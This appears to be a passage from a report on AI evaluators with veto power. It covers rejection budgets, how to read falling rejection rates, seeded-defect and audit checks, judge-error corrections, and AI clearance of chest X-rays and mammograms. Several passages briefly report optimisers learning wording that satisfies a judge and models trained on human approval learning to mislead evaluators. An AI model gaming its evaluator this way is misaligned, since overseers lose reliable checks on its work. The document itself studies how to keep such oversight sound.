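A simple safeguard is a rejection budget, which limits how many times an author can try again. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes an AI agent with a budget for each stage of its work. If the agent uses up a budget, it declines to answer and names the stage that failed. In a small pilot with an 8-billion-parameter model, agents without checks answered none of the ten questions and ran until they hit a limit on steps or text. One version with checks and budgets answered eight and declined the other two.

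The ten attempts were five questions asked twice, with identical outcomes, so the result amounts to four questions out of five. Afoud and Wu also acknowledge that a separate rule against repeating the same action may explain much of the improvement. Their pilot still shows why a budget is necessary. In another version, an AI judge rejected all five of the agent's plans, repeatedly objecting that a plan did not guarantee two things were the same. No plan could guarantee that before the agent looked them up, so without a budget the agent could have kept revising forever.

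Anthropic uses a similar limit in Claude Code, where repeated blocks return the decision to the user. Whether an organisation should drop outputs that run out of tries or refer them to a person depends on why the evaluator kept rejecting them. In the running example, if the three tries are independent and revision has no effect, 256 defective outputs and one sound one would run out of tries, so dropping them would be sensible. But if the evaluator repeats its first verdict each time, the 475 sound outputs that it wrongly rejected will also run out of tries, and only a person can recover them.

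Referring exhausted outputs to a person can cancel the benefit of the veto if the person doesn't know about the earlier rejections. A human who catches 70% of defects would approve 77 of the 256 exhausted defective outputs. Adding the 73 approved after passing the evaluator gives 150, the same as without the AI. If seeing the rejection history raised the human's catch rate on the exhausted outputs to 90%, the total would fall to about 99.

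The history is also useful for outputs that eventually pass. The table shows how many of these are defective, first if revision never fixes a defect and then if each revision fixes 75% of defects. Both columns assume that revision never makes a sound output defective.

| The output passes on | Defective share if revision mends nothing | Defective share if revision mends 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The first try | 1.1% | 1.1% |
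| The second try | 15% | 2.6% |
| The third try | 74% | 4.1% |

An approver who sees only "passed" would treat all these outputs alike. The approver can record a first decision before opening the rejection history, as with the AI's comments. An organisation could also have a second reader review anything that passed on a later try.

Wahi's PROCTOR allows three attempts, partly because the optimiser retains the objections to its earlier drafts. Wahi concedes that a draft accepted on the third attempt may only be better at satisfying the judge. He therefore recommends treating the judge's verdicts as advice. After each change that passes both the mechanical checks and the judge, the system reruns its tests and undoes the change if the results get worse. These reruns caught six changes that the judge had approved, one of which cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

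Some of Wahi's test cases also stay hidden from the optimiser, so it can't tailor its changes to them. On the largest set, an optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones, so the improvement was probably real. Most of the other sets were too small to show this, and all the experiments used one family of models.

Changing the order of a judge's steps may help more than telling it to be careful. Wahi reworded a judge's scoring rules four times without lasting gains, but requiring the judge to give its reasons before the score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the result, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Writing the answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers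 are easy to compare, and it made the smallest judge worse.

An organisation can also keep the judge with the veto out of training and revision. One judge comments on drafts, and another, whose comments the author never sees, checks the finished work once. This gives the author less chance to learn the second judge's preferences, but the untrained judge in Zhou's experiment was also fooled, so the final check should draw on different evidence too. Human approvers face the same risk if their decisions become training data. Zhou cites research in which training on human approval taught models to mislead their evaluators.

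## How to read a falling rejection rate

Suppose the evaluator in the running example rejected 8.75% of outputs last quarter and 6% this quarter. Whether the fall is good news depends on what caused it, though managers may welcome it because it means fewer delays and complaints.

The rejection rate is the defect rate times the catch rate, plus the share of sound outputs times the false-alarm rate. Last quarter it was 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%. A change in the defect rate, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate alone could have lowered it to 6%.

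| What changed | Defective outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Defective outputs passed to the human | Defective outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (last quarter) | 400 | 475 | 100 | 30 |
| Defect rate fell from 5% to 1.3% | 107 | 493 | 27 | 8 |
| Catch rate fell from 80% to 25% | 125 | 475 | 375 | 112 |
| False-alarm rate fell from 5% to 2.1% | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |

If the defect rate fell, authors are submitting better work. If the false-alarm rate fell, the organisation is losing 275 fewer sound outputs, and no more defective ones are getting through. But if the catch rate fell, the human is approving nearly four times as many defective outputs as before. The logs contain 600 rejections in all three cases.

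A steady rejection rate isn't reassuring either, because a rising defect rate can offset a falling catch rate. If the defect rate doubled to 10% while the catch rate fell to 42.5%, the evaluator would still reject 8.75% of outputs, but it would pass 575 defective ones per 10,000 outputs instead of 100.

A fall in the rejection rate can be due to chance when batches are small. In batches of 200, a fall from 8.75% to 6% is a drop from about 18 rejections to 12, which could easily be luck. The same fall in batches of 10,000 is far too large to be chance.

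### When authors anticipate the veto

The veto itself can lower the defect rate. Authors who know that an evaluator will stop careless work may check it more thoroughly or not submit it. Suppose that authors hold back 375 of the 500 defective outputs and submit everything else. The evaluator then receives 9,625 outputs, of which 1.3% are defective, and rejects 6% of them. It stops only 100 defective outputs, but the veto has kept out 475 in total. A manager who looked only at the 100 might switch the evaluator off, and authors could then submit the other 375 as well.

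Political scientists have studied this effect in the American president's veto. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber of Congress vote to override the veto. Cameron (2008), in *Veto Bargaining*, finds that presidents use the veto sparingly but still gain concessions with it. In a later review, *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron reports that presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. The share rose as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress.

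Vetoes are rare partly because Congress tries to write bills that the president will sign. In the standard theory, a veto happens when Congress misjudges what the president will accept, or when both sides gamble on the override vote. A president who would sign anything and a president whose every objection Congress anticipates could both go a whole term without vetoing a bill, although the second would have had far more influence on the law.

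George W. Bush and Barack Obama vetoed 12 bills each. Their administrations also issued nearly 350 written veto threats, not counting threats against spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020). About 85% of the threats concerned bills that never reached the president. Alexander Hamilton predicted in 1788 that the veto would often have "a silent and unperceived though forcible operation". But contentious bills often fail without a veto threat, and the Research Service says its method makes it hard to determine the direct effect of any one threat.

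Cameron points to a more basic obstacle. Every president has had the veto, so nobody can compare laws made with and without it. An organisation can make that comparison for an evaluator's veto. It could tell a random half of its authors that the evaluator will not block their work for a month, run the evaluator silently on that work, and have people review everything as usual. If those authors submit more defective work than the others, the difference measures how much the veto deters defective work. The experiment is reasonable only where human review alone is enough protection for a month.

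Anticipating rejection can also do harm. Authors may hold back sound but unusual work that they expect the evaluator to reject, and nobody will count those losses. They may also learn which wording the evaluator accepts, as the optimiser in Wahi's contract-review system did, which lowers the catch rate but not the defect rate.

Cameron also warns that trivial vetoes can swamp important ones in a simple count. Most of Grover Cleveland's 304 first-term vetoes struck down bills giving benefits to individual veterans who did not qualify for them. Similarly, an evaluator's rejection rate may fall because the evaluator has stopped objecting to punctuation or because it has stopped noticing wrong payment amounts. Calculating separate rates for serious and minor objections would show which.

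### Running the evaluator on old work

One of the cheapest tests is for the organisation to run today's evaluator on last quarter's outputs, which needs no human readers. If it again rejects about 8.75% of them, the evaluator probably hasn't changed, so the fall in the rejection rate probably comes from a change in the outputs. If it rejects about 6%, the evaluator has changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the model or someone edited its instructions.

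To find out how the evaluator has changed, the organisation needs a fixed set of outputs, called a frozen set, that people have already sorted into sound and defective. Running the evaluator on this set after every update shows whether it now catches fewer defects or rejects fewer sound outputs.

A frozen set can't show a fall in the catch rate caused by a change in the work. Suppose last quarter's 500 defects consisted of 410 arithmetic errors, of which the evaluator catches 95%, and 90 misread regulations, of which it catches 10%. It would catch about 400 and miss about 100. If authors then eliminated every arithmetic error, the defect rate would fall from 5% to 0.9% and the rejection rate to 5%. The evaluator would perform exactly as before on the frozen set. But 81 defective outputs would still reach the human, only about a fifth fewer than before, even though defects had fallen by 82%.

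### What airports have learned from seeded defects

Regular tests of reactor sensors make the long fall in reactor trips believable. Seeding defects in the outputs an AI evaluator reviews provides a similar check. With 100 seeded defects, an organisation can estimate a catch rate near 80% to within about 8 percentage points, which is more than enough to detect a drop to 25%. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 70% takes about 300 seeded defects in each period.

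Airports have the longest published record of this kind of test. They use threat image projection, in which scanners insert fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The airport inserted them into 2.9% of bags.

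The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these covert tests, the screeners found the item 79% of the time. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projections had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

But screeners found projections more often than real items, and Buser and colleagues caution that a screener who finds 90% of projections will probably find a smaller share of real threats. Some projections are too easy to spot because they look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could make the technique less effective. Defects an organisation invents for its evaluator may likewise be more obvious than those authors make by accident. Seeds are therefore better for detecting a change in the catch rate than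 for measuring its exact level.

Even a change in the score can be ambiguous. The screeners' average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. An AI evaluator's score on seeds can rise for a similar reason if staff adjust its instructions until it catches them. Keeping some seeds away from the people who adjust the instructions, and regularly adding real defects from audits and incidents, would reduce this problem.

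Scoring human approvers individually takes far more seeds than scoring a single AI evaluator. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projections each screener had to see before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The number rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because by then most screeners scored so highly that they were hard to tell apart. A person who reviews for eight hours a week, at 15 minutes per output, reads 32 outputs. If 2.9% of them were seeds, that person would see about one a week and need two years to reach 100. For most organisations, pooling the results of all their approvers makes more sense.

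### Auditing what the evaluator passes

Seeds show how the evaluator handles defects that someone thought to plant. To find out what it misses in real work, experts have to read a random sample of the outputs it passes. If a share d of those outputs is defective, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one defective output is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

In the original running example, 1.1% of passed outputs are defective, so an expert who spots every defect would need to read about 270 passed outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But auditors are as prone as approvers to overlook rare defects, and an expert who catches 70% of them would need to read about 390.

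Suppose the rejection rate has fallen to 6%. A sample of 270 passed outputs would contain, on average, about 11 defective ones if the catch rate had collapsed, three if only the false-alarm rate had fallen, and fewer than one if the defect rate had fallen. Finding none would practically rule out a collapse in the catch rate, but it would not show which of the other two explanations is right. The sample would have no defects 46% of the time if the defect rate had fallen and 6% of the time if only the false-alarm rate had.

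A small sample of rejected outputs can distinguish those two explanations. Among 50 rejected outputs, about 33 (67%) will be defective if the false-alarm rate has fallen, compared with about nine (18%) if the defect rate has fallen. The organisation can therefore distinguish all three explanations with 320 readings, or about 80 hours of work.

Measuring the defect rate precisely takes many more readings than finding one defect. Estimating a rate of 1.1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,600 readings.

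An organisation may prefer to audit the outputs that look riskiest, because this finds more defects per hour. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand research that AI systems carry out. It lets auditors choose most cases by importance, novelty or signs that nobody reviewed them, but recommends picking some at random so that auditors can follow trends. Otherwise a rise in defects found may mean only that the auditors have become better at choosing where to look.

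A mixed sample can still give an estimate if the organisation records each output's chance of selection. Suppose experts read half of the 1,000 passed outputs with the lowest confidence scores and 5% of the other 8,400. They find 20 defective outputs in the first group and two in the second. Each defect found in the first group represents two defects and each in the second represents 20, so the estimate is 40 + 40 = 80 defective outputs. The selection should also be unpredictable, because the AI's decisions may adapt to past audits. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) allows for such adaptation in its rules for reviewing as few AI decisions as possible.

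Some audits cover only flagged outputs. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of the flagged transcripts. These reviews can show how many flags are false alarms, but not what the monitors missed. If the number of flags halved, the reviews alone could not show whether the monitors had become worse at finding problems. The same statistics apply to rejections.

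### Correcting the rate for the evaluator's errors

An organisation that knows its evaluator's catch rate c and false-alarm rate f can rearrange the formula for the rejection rate r to estimate the defect rate q:

q = (r − f) / (c − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges. With last quarter's error rates and this quarter's rejection rate, it gives (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1.3%.

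That answer is right only if the error rates haven't changed. If the catch rate has fallen to 25%, the correct calculation is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05), or 5%. Lee and colleagues show that this correction, unlike several alternatives, remains accurate when the share of defective work shifts, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. A falling rejection rate puts that assumption in doubt, so the organisation has to measure the error rates again before using the formula.

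The estimate is also imprecise when defects are rare. Suppose people label 100 defective and 100 sound outputs to measure the error rates. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the estimated defect rate of 1.3% has a margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to 7%. Most of the rejections are false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of 6% instead of 5% would explain all of them.

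Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels would put nearly 90% of them on sound outputs here. Even with 2,000 labels, this split would give a margin of about 1.5 points. If people instead read 2,000 randomly chosen outputs and counted the defective ones, the margin would be about 0.5 points. The correction works best when the judge is accurate and about half the work is defective.

Lee and colleagues also compared the two approaches on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

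An evaluator's results need correcting even when they agree closely with people's judgments. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that a real judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters could produce a highly significant but false finding. An organisation could make the same mistake by comparing two teams' rejection rates. If the evaluator is biased against one team's writing style, it will reject that team's work more often even if the work is just as good.

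Arawjo's method estimates the evaluator's bias from a small sample that people have also labelled, then removes that bias. His rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and human labels should be at least 0.4 for the evaluator to be worth using, and that below 0.2 it is too poor. The evaluator in the running example scores about 0.33. If its catch rate fell to 25%, it would score about 0.03, and its verdicts would add almost nothing to the human labels.

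### When factories relax inspection

Manufacturers have long had rules for deciding when a good record justifies less checking. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers goods that arrive in batches. An inspector examines a random sample from each batch and refuses the batch if the sample contains too many defective items. The inspector also moves between normal, tightened and reduced inspection according to recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out when:

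| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Inspectors refuse two of five or fewer consecutive batches |
| Tightened | Normal | Inspectors accept five consecutive batches |
| Normal | Reduced | A running score of good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced | Normal | Inspectors refuse one batch |
| Tightened | No more sampling inspection | Inspectors refuse five batches under tightened inspection |

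A supplier needs a long run of good results to earn lighter inspection and loses it after one refused batch. ISO says the switching rules are meant to protect the buyer when quality falls and to reward consistently good quality with lower inspection costs. The 2026 edition adds a step in which inspectors skip randomly chosen batches once both the producer and the product have qualified. The rules also apply beyond factory goods, and the previous edition, ISO (1999), listed data, records and administrative procedures.

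In a veto-only workflow, relaxing inspection means letting some outputs that the evaluator passes go ahead without a human reading them. A factory earns lighter inspection through random samples that inspectors have examined, and an AI evaluator's low rejection rate is no substitute for those samples. An organisation that relaxed human review whenever the rejection rate fell below 7% would do so just when the evaluator's catch rate had collapsed and 375 defective outputs were reaching the human instead of 100.

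Suppose instead that experts read a random 80 of every 1,000 passed outputs. If three or more are defective, the batch fails and they read all of it. If two of five consecutive batches fail, people go back to reading everything. With 1.1% of passed outputs defective, the chance of this happening in the first five batches is about 3%. If the catch rate fell to 25%, 4% of passed outputs would be defective and the chance would be 93%. Detecting the problem within those five batches would take at most 400 routine readings, plus the time to read the failed batches. These figures assume that the experts spot every defect.

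Before the organisation relaxes its review of passed outputs, its experts need to read enough of them without finding a defect to show that the defect rate is one it will tolerate in unread work. If they find no defects in 600 randomly chosen passed outputs, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% are defective. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no defects, or 750 hours of reading at 15 minutes each.

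ISO intends its rules to apply separately to each producer and each production process. The record for an AI evaluator should therefore restart with a new model version, rewritten instructions or a new type of document. An organisation whose supplier updates the model every few months may never collect 3,000 clean readings on one version. The organisation could carry over some of the old record if the new version gives nearly the same verdicts on a frozen set, although this agreement would not show how the new version handles kinds of defect missing from the set.

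Some outputs should stay outside the scheme no matter how good the record is. Finding no defects in 3,000 readings is compatible with a defect rate of one in 2,000, which may be harmless in product descriptions but intolerable in instructions for giving a drug.

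## Medical scans that AI may clear as normal without a human

Two European certificates allow AI to clear medical scans, which is the reverse of a veto. If the AI is almost certain that nothing is wrong, it reports the scan as normal and no radiologist sees it. Every other scan goes to a radiologist as before, so the AI can't diagnose an illness.

When an AI can clear scans as normal, wrongly clearing an abnormal scan is worse than wrongly flagging a normal one, because no radiologist reads a cleared scan, while a flagged scan gets the reading it would have had anyway. Developers therefore set a very high threshold for clearing scans and accept a false-alarm rate that would make the AI useless as a veto.

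The table shows clearance applied to the running example, first with the original evaluator and then with a cautious one that catches 99% of defective outputs but also flags 72% of sound ones.

| Arrangement | Outputs people read | Defective outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 10,000 | 150 |
| Original evaluator clears | 875 | 220 |
| Cautious evaluator clears | 7,335 | about 154 |

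The original evaluator saves 33 hours of reading for each extra defective output it lets through. The cautious evaluator saves 190 hours for each, but only 666 hours in total. Neither brings the number of missed defective outputs below 150, and no evaluator could by clearing outputs alone, because clearance removes human readings without adding a check. The number would fall only if people read the remaining work more carefully, or if the AI also pointed out defects that people had missed.

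### Chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the first CE mark (which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union) for reporting normal chest X-rays without a human. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran an AI tool on the X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals. Morton (2023), in *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, identifies the tool as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists determined which X-rays were abnormal. The AI caught 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the reports by the hospitals' own radiologists.

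That comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage. The three radiologists counted every abnormality, including slight wear in the spine, which a radiologist looking for pneumonia may not bother to report. Comparing only critical findings is fairer, and the difference is still large. The AI caught 99.8% of them, and the hospital reports included 93.5%.

The AI cleared only 120 of the 429 normal films, or 28%. Nearly three-quarters of the patients had something abnormal, so those 120 made up 7.8% of all films. The AI also cleared ten abnormal films. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that nine of the ten had minor findings, such as an extra rib. The tenth patient had pneumonia, which a CT scan revealed about five hours later. The hospital's report had also called that X-ray normal.

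A second Danish study, described in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), tested a commercial AI tool at different levels of caution on X-rays from 1,961 patients. The maker had not intended the tool for this use. It cleared 24.5% of the 730 unremarkable films at its strictest setting and 52.7% at its loosest, where it still caught 98% of the films with clinically important findings.

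The looser setting clears about 206 more unremarkable films, but also about 23 more films with a real finding, or roughly one for every nine unremarkable ones. In a trial that Carey describes in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, reading a chest X-ray took about 189 seconds without AI help. At that speed, the looser setting saves only about half an hour of reading for each extra finding it misses.

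The AI's mistakes were also worse on average. When the researchers set the tool to miss as many films as the hospital reports did, it missed a critical finding on 2.2% of the films with findings that mattered, against 1.1% for the reports, according to Physician's Weekly's *AI off label tool can correctly exclude pathology in chest radiographs* (2024). Louis Plesner, who led both studies, suggests that radiologists consider the patient's condition when they interpret a film and the AI does not. In one case, a radiologist sent a 67-year-old woman for a CT scan because of a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening. The AI missed the tumour at its loosest setting but not at the stricter ones. Plesner concludes that an AI has to catch more than radiologists do before it can replace their reading.

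Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested a different product on 63,083 films from five NHS hospital sites in Britain over a year. The trial was silent, meaning the AI ran on real patients' scans but its verdicts didn't affect anyone's care. It classified 12,422 films (20%) as normal. The radiologists' reports appeared to disagree on about 750 of these, but 412 of the apparent disagreements were errors by the software that sorted the reports. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses.

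Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 of all 63,083 films. Among only the films that the AI would have cleared, the rate is one in 400. The true rate may be higher, because the trial could detect a miss only where the radiologist's report disagreed with the AI.

The share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal depends mostly on who is being scanned. The first two rows below come from the 2023 Danish study and the NHS trial. The other two come from *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a rapid review of 11 studies.

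| Setting | Films | Abnormal films caught | Films cleared | Abnormal share of cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 99.1% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| NHS hospitals | 63,083 | 97% | 20% | 6% |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 96.2% | 71.5% | 0.08% |
| Indian general population | 1,012,851 | 66.7% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The AI in the Indian study missed a third of the abnormal films, but 99.9% of the films it cleared were normal because only 0.3% of all the films were abnormal. A supplier that advertises how few of its cleared scans turn out to be abnormal gives almost no information about safety unless it also reports what share of abnormal scans its AI catches.

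Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these tools are ready for clinical practice. Their best evidence is a Russian study, also led by Vasilev, in which an AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 routine check-up films. According to the review, the AI missed 290 abnormal films and raised no false alarms. That would mean that 45% of the films were abnormal, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. Perhaps the study counted as abnormal every film that the AI did not clear, or the review reconstructed the figures incorrectly. The review also rated five of its 11 studies, including the 2023 Danish one, at high risk of bias.

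### What PRAIM proves about clearance

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 12 breast screening sites in Germany from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists in Germany normally read each mammogram independently. If either suspects something, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The sites could use software from Vara, a Berlin company whose co-founder Stefan Bunk co-wrote the paper.

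The software labelled 57% of mammograms normal, marked about 1.5% as highly suspicious and left the rest unclassified. It also had a "safety net" for the highly suspicious ones. The radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, the software raised an alert, marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologist could accept or dismiss the alert.

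The analysis covered 461,818 women, and at least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the group without AI. They also recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3).

Those figures depend heavily on the adjustment. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and some used it to read the mammograms it labelled normal, then switched to another program for the harder ones. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 against 38.4). Eisemann and colleagues tested their correction in several ways and the result barely changed, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction. More than half of the extra detections were of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form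 of cancer that may never spread, so some of them could lead to unnecessary treatment.

PRAIM did not test whether AI could clear mammograms without a human, because radiologists still read every mammogram the AI labelled normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on mammograms for which the AI gave no verdict. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* makes the same point about Vara's later certificate, which cites PRAIM as its foundation.

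Because people did read them, the study gives an idea of what clearance would have missed. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms labelled normal, or 1.6% of all the cancers detected. To find them, they recalled 3,067 women, 68 for each cancer. At the average of 39 seconds for such a mammogram, two readings of each would take about 5,700 hours, or 126 hours per cancer. The same calculation for the other mammograms gives one cancer every 2.6 hours. (Eisemann and colleagues could time only the radiologists who used the software.)

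The true number of cancers among the mammograms labelled normal may be higher than 45, since radiologists may have missed some too. Seeing the label may also have made them less careful. In the AI group they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms labelled normal, compared with 2.3 in the other group. With so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance or to which cases radiologists chose to read with the software. But automation bias would also produce such a difference, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label may prevent needless recalls through that bias.

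Eisemann and colleagues also recalculated the results as if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI labelled normal. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower. This is the closest PRAIM comes to evidence for clearance, but most of the benefit comes from the safety net. In the AI group, clearance would have missed 20 cancers, while accepted safety-net alerts led to the diagnosis of 204. They say that radiologists would otherwise have missed those 204, though the second reader might have caught some of them. The radiologists dismissed about half of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and nobody yet knows how many of those were right.

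Three earlier prospective studies that Eisemann and colleagues cite also found more cancers with AI, but all of them had at least one radiologist read every case. One used AI to choose between single and double reading, another replaced one of the two readers with AI, and the third added AI as an extra reader.

### Why clearance has defenders

A missed cancer can be fatal, which would normally argue for more checking. Defenders of AI clearance reply that the checking finds very little. Vara says that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and more than 99% show no cancer. In chest imaging, scans that AI doesn't clear may wait a long time for a radiologist to read them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated 330,000 X-rays in Britain that have waited more than 30 days for a report. If AI cleared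 the easy films, radiologists could reach a film with a tumour sooner.

Radiologists also miss cancers, so some of the cancers an AI misses would have been missed anyway. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, separated these from the cancers radiologists had caught, using 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution. Radiologists had missed 148 of the 864 cancers, or 17%. Mirai, an open-source AI model, scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer within a year, and the researchers simulated clearing all mammograms that scored at or below various thresholds.

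| Highest score cleared | Mammograms cleared | Cancers cleared | Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | Needless recalls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | 593 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 2,444 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 4,109 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 5,803 |

The fourth column shows the real loss. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists might make up for this loss by reading the remaining mammograms better, since they would have fewer to read and cancer would be more common among them. If radiologists caught 30% of the cancers they used to miss in that group, clearing 36% of mammograms would not reduce the total number of cancers detected. The 30% is an assumption for illustration.

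To break even at a score of 0.05, radiologists would have to catch 23% of the cancers they used to miss among the remaining mammograms. At 0.10 they would have to catch 75%, and at 0.20 even catching every one would not be enough. Expecting 23% may be optimistic, because clearing at 0.05 raises the share of remaining mammograms with cancer only from 0.76% to 1.1%, a small change compared with those in the experiments on rare targets.

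Clearing scans more aggressively would cut human reading of three-dimensional mammograms by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, according to a Norwegian simulation reported in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal.

The time saved may be smaller than it sounds. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that reading screening mammograms takes 6.5 person-years annually in Norway, only 9% of breast radiologists' work there. Clearing 57% of mammograms, as in PRAIM, would save at most 3.7 person-years, or about 5% of their work. Recalls take nearly as much time as reading. Hovda and colleagues estimate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra tests would take more time than AI would save by replacing one of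 the two readers.

Mistaken clearances also come to light in a way that false rejections don't. A woman whose cancer the AI missed will eventually develop symptoms or have another mammogram, and the screening programme can then compare her diagnosis with the earlier scan, even if nobody read that scan at the time. But this takes time, and Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to count these cancers.

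### Vara's certificate and its monitoring system

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced a CE certificate that lets its software report clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist involved. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining mammograms. The certificate covers organised screening of the general population, so it doesn't apply to a woman who has found a lump.

Vara credits the certificate partly to a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets the clearance threshold at each site and monitors changes in the X-ray equipment, software health and daily performance. According to The Next Web, it also tracks cancer detection and recall rates. If a signal goes outside its limits, ATMON returns the site to full human reading. In December 2025, nine months before the announcement, the radiologist Warren Gefter argued in the debate reported by Carey that there was no reliable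 way to detect such drift in real time.

How quickly ATMON could detect a problem depends on the signal. The median PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month. If the share of mammograms labelled normal rose from 57% to 62%, the change would be clear from one month's figures. But that site would find only about 12 cancers a month, so a one-fifth fall in that number would take about eight months to stand out from ordinary variation. Signals that change quickly enough to detect within a month can therefore show that something has changed, such as the X-ray machine, but not whether the AI is missing cancers.

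Radiologists could also read a random sample of cleared scans, which Nash and colleagues recommend for chest X-rays. At the NHS trial's rate of one significant miss in 400, about 1,200 readings would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. In PRAIM, radiologists found a cancer in only one of every 5,800 mammograms labelled normal, so the same chance would take about 17,500 readings, or 190 hours. A national programme could do that regularly, but a single site could not.

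A hospital can return to human reading only if it still has the radiologists to do it. At the median PRAIM site, this would add about 25 hours of reading a month, which most sites could probably manage. But a hospital that had used AI clearance to cope with a severe shortage of radiologists might have no one to do the extra reading.

The Next Web reports that Vara expects no screening programme to switch immediately, and that some countries' guidelines forbid AI from clearing scans alone. Germany, Vara's home market, would presumably need new rules first, because its binding guideline has two radiologists read each mammogram. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of medical AI from August 2028. Vara presents ATMON as meeting that duty, though watching a site's statistics is much looser oversight than reading its scans. Hovda and colleagues understood the Act to require a person to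 oversee AI decisions, but noted that it does not define "overseen".

### Objections from radiologists and lawyers

In Carey's account of the debate, the radiologist Saurabh Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist repeats. But a laboratory can test its counter on a sample with a known count, and the result doesn't depend on what the doctor was looking for, as the definition of a normal chest X-ray does. Nash and colleagues point out that "normal" means something different for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease than for a healthy young one, and that studies define the term differently. They add that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who read the referral could say so, whereas an automatic report might only reassure the doctor.

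AI may also miss unusual findings. In the second Danish study, the AI's loosest setting cleared a film on which a catheter may have entered the wrong vein. Most of the significant misses in the NHS trial involved subtle or overlapping lesions. An AI's confidence about a scan may cover only the conditions its developers trained it to find.

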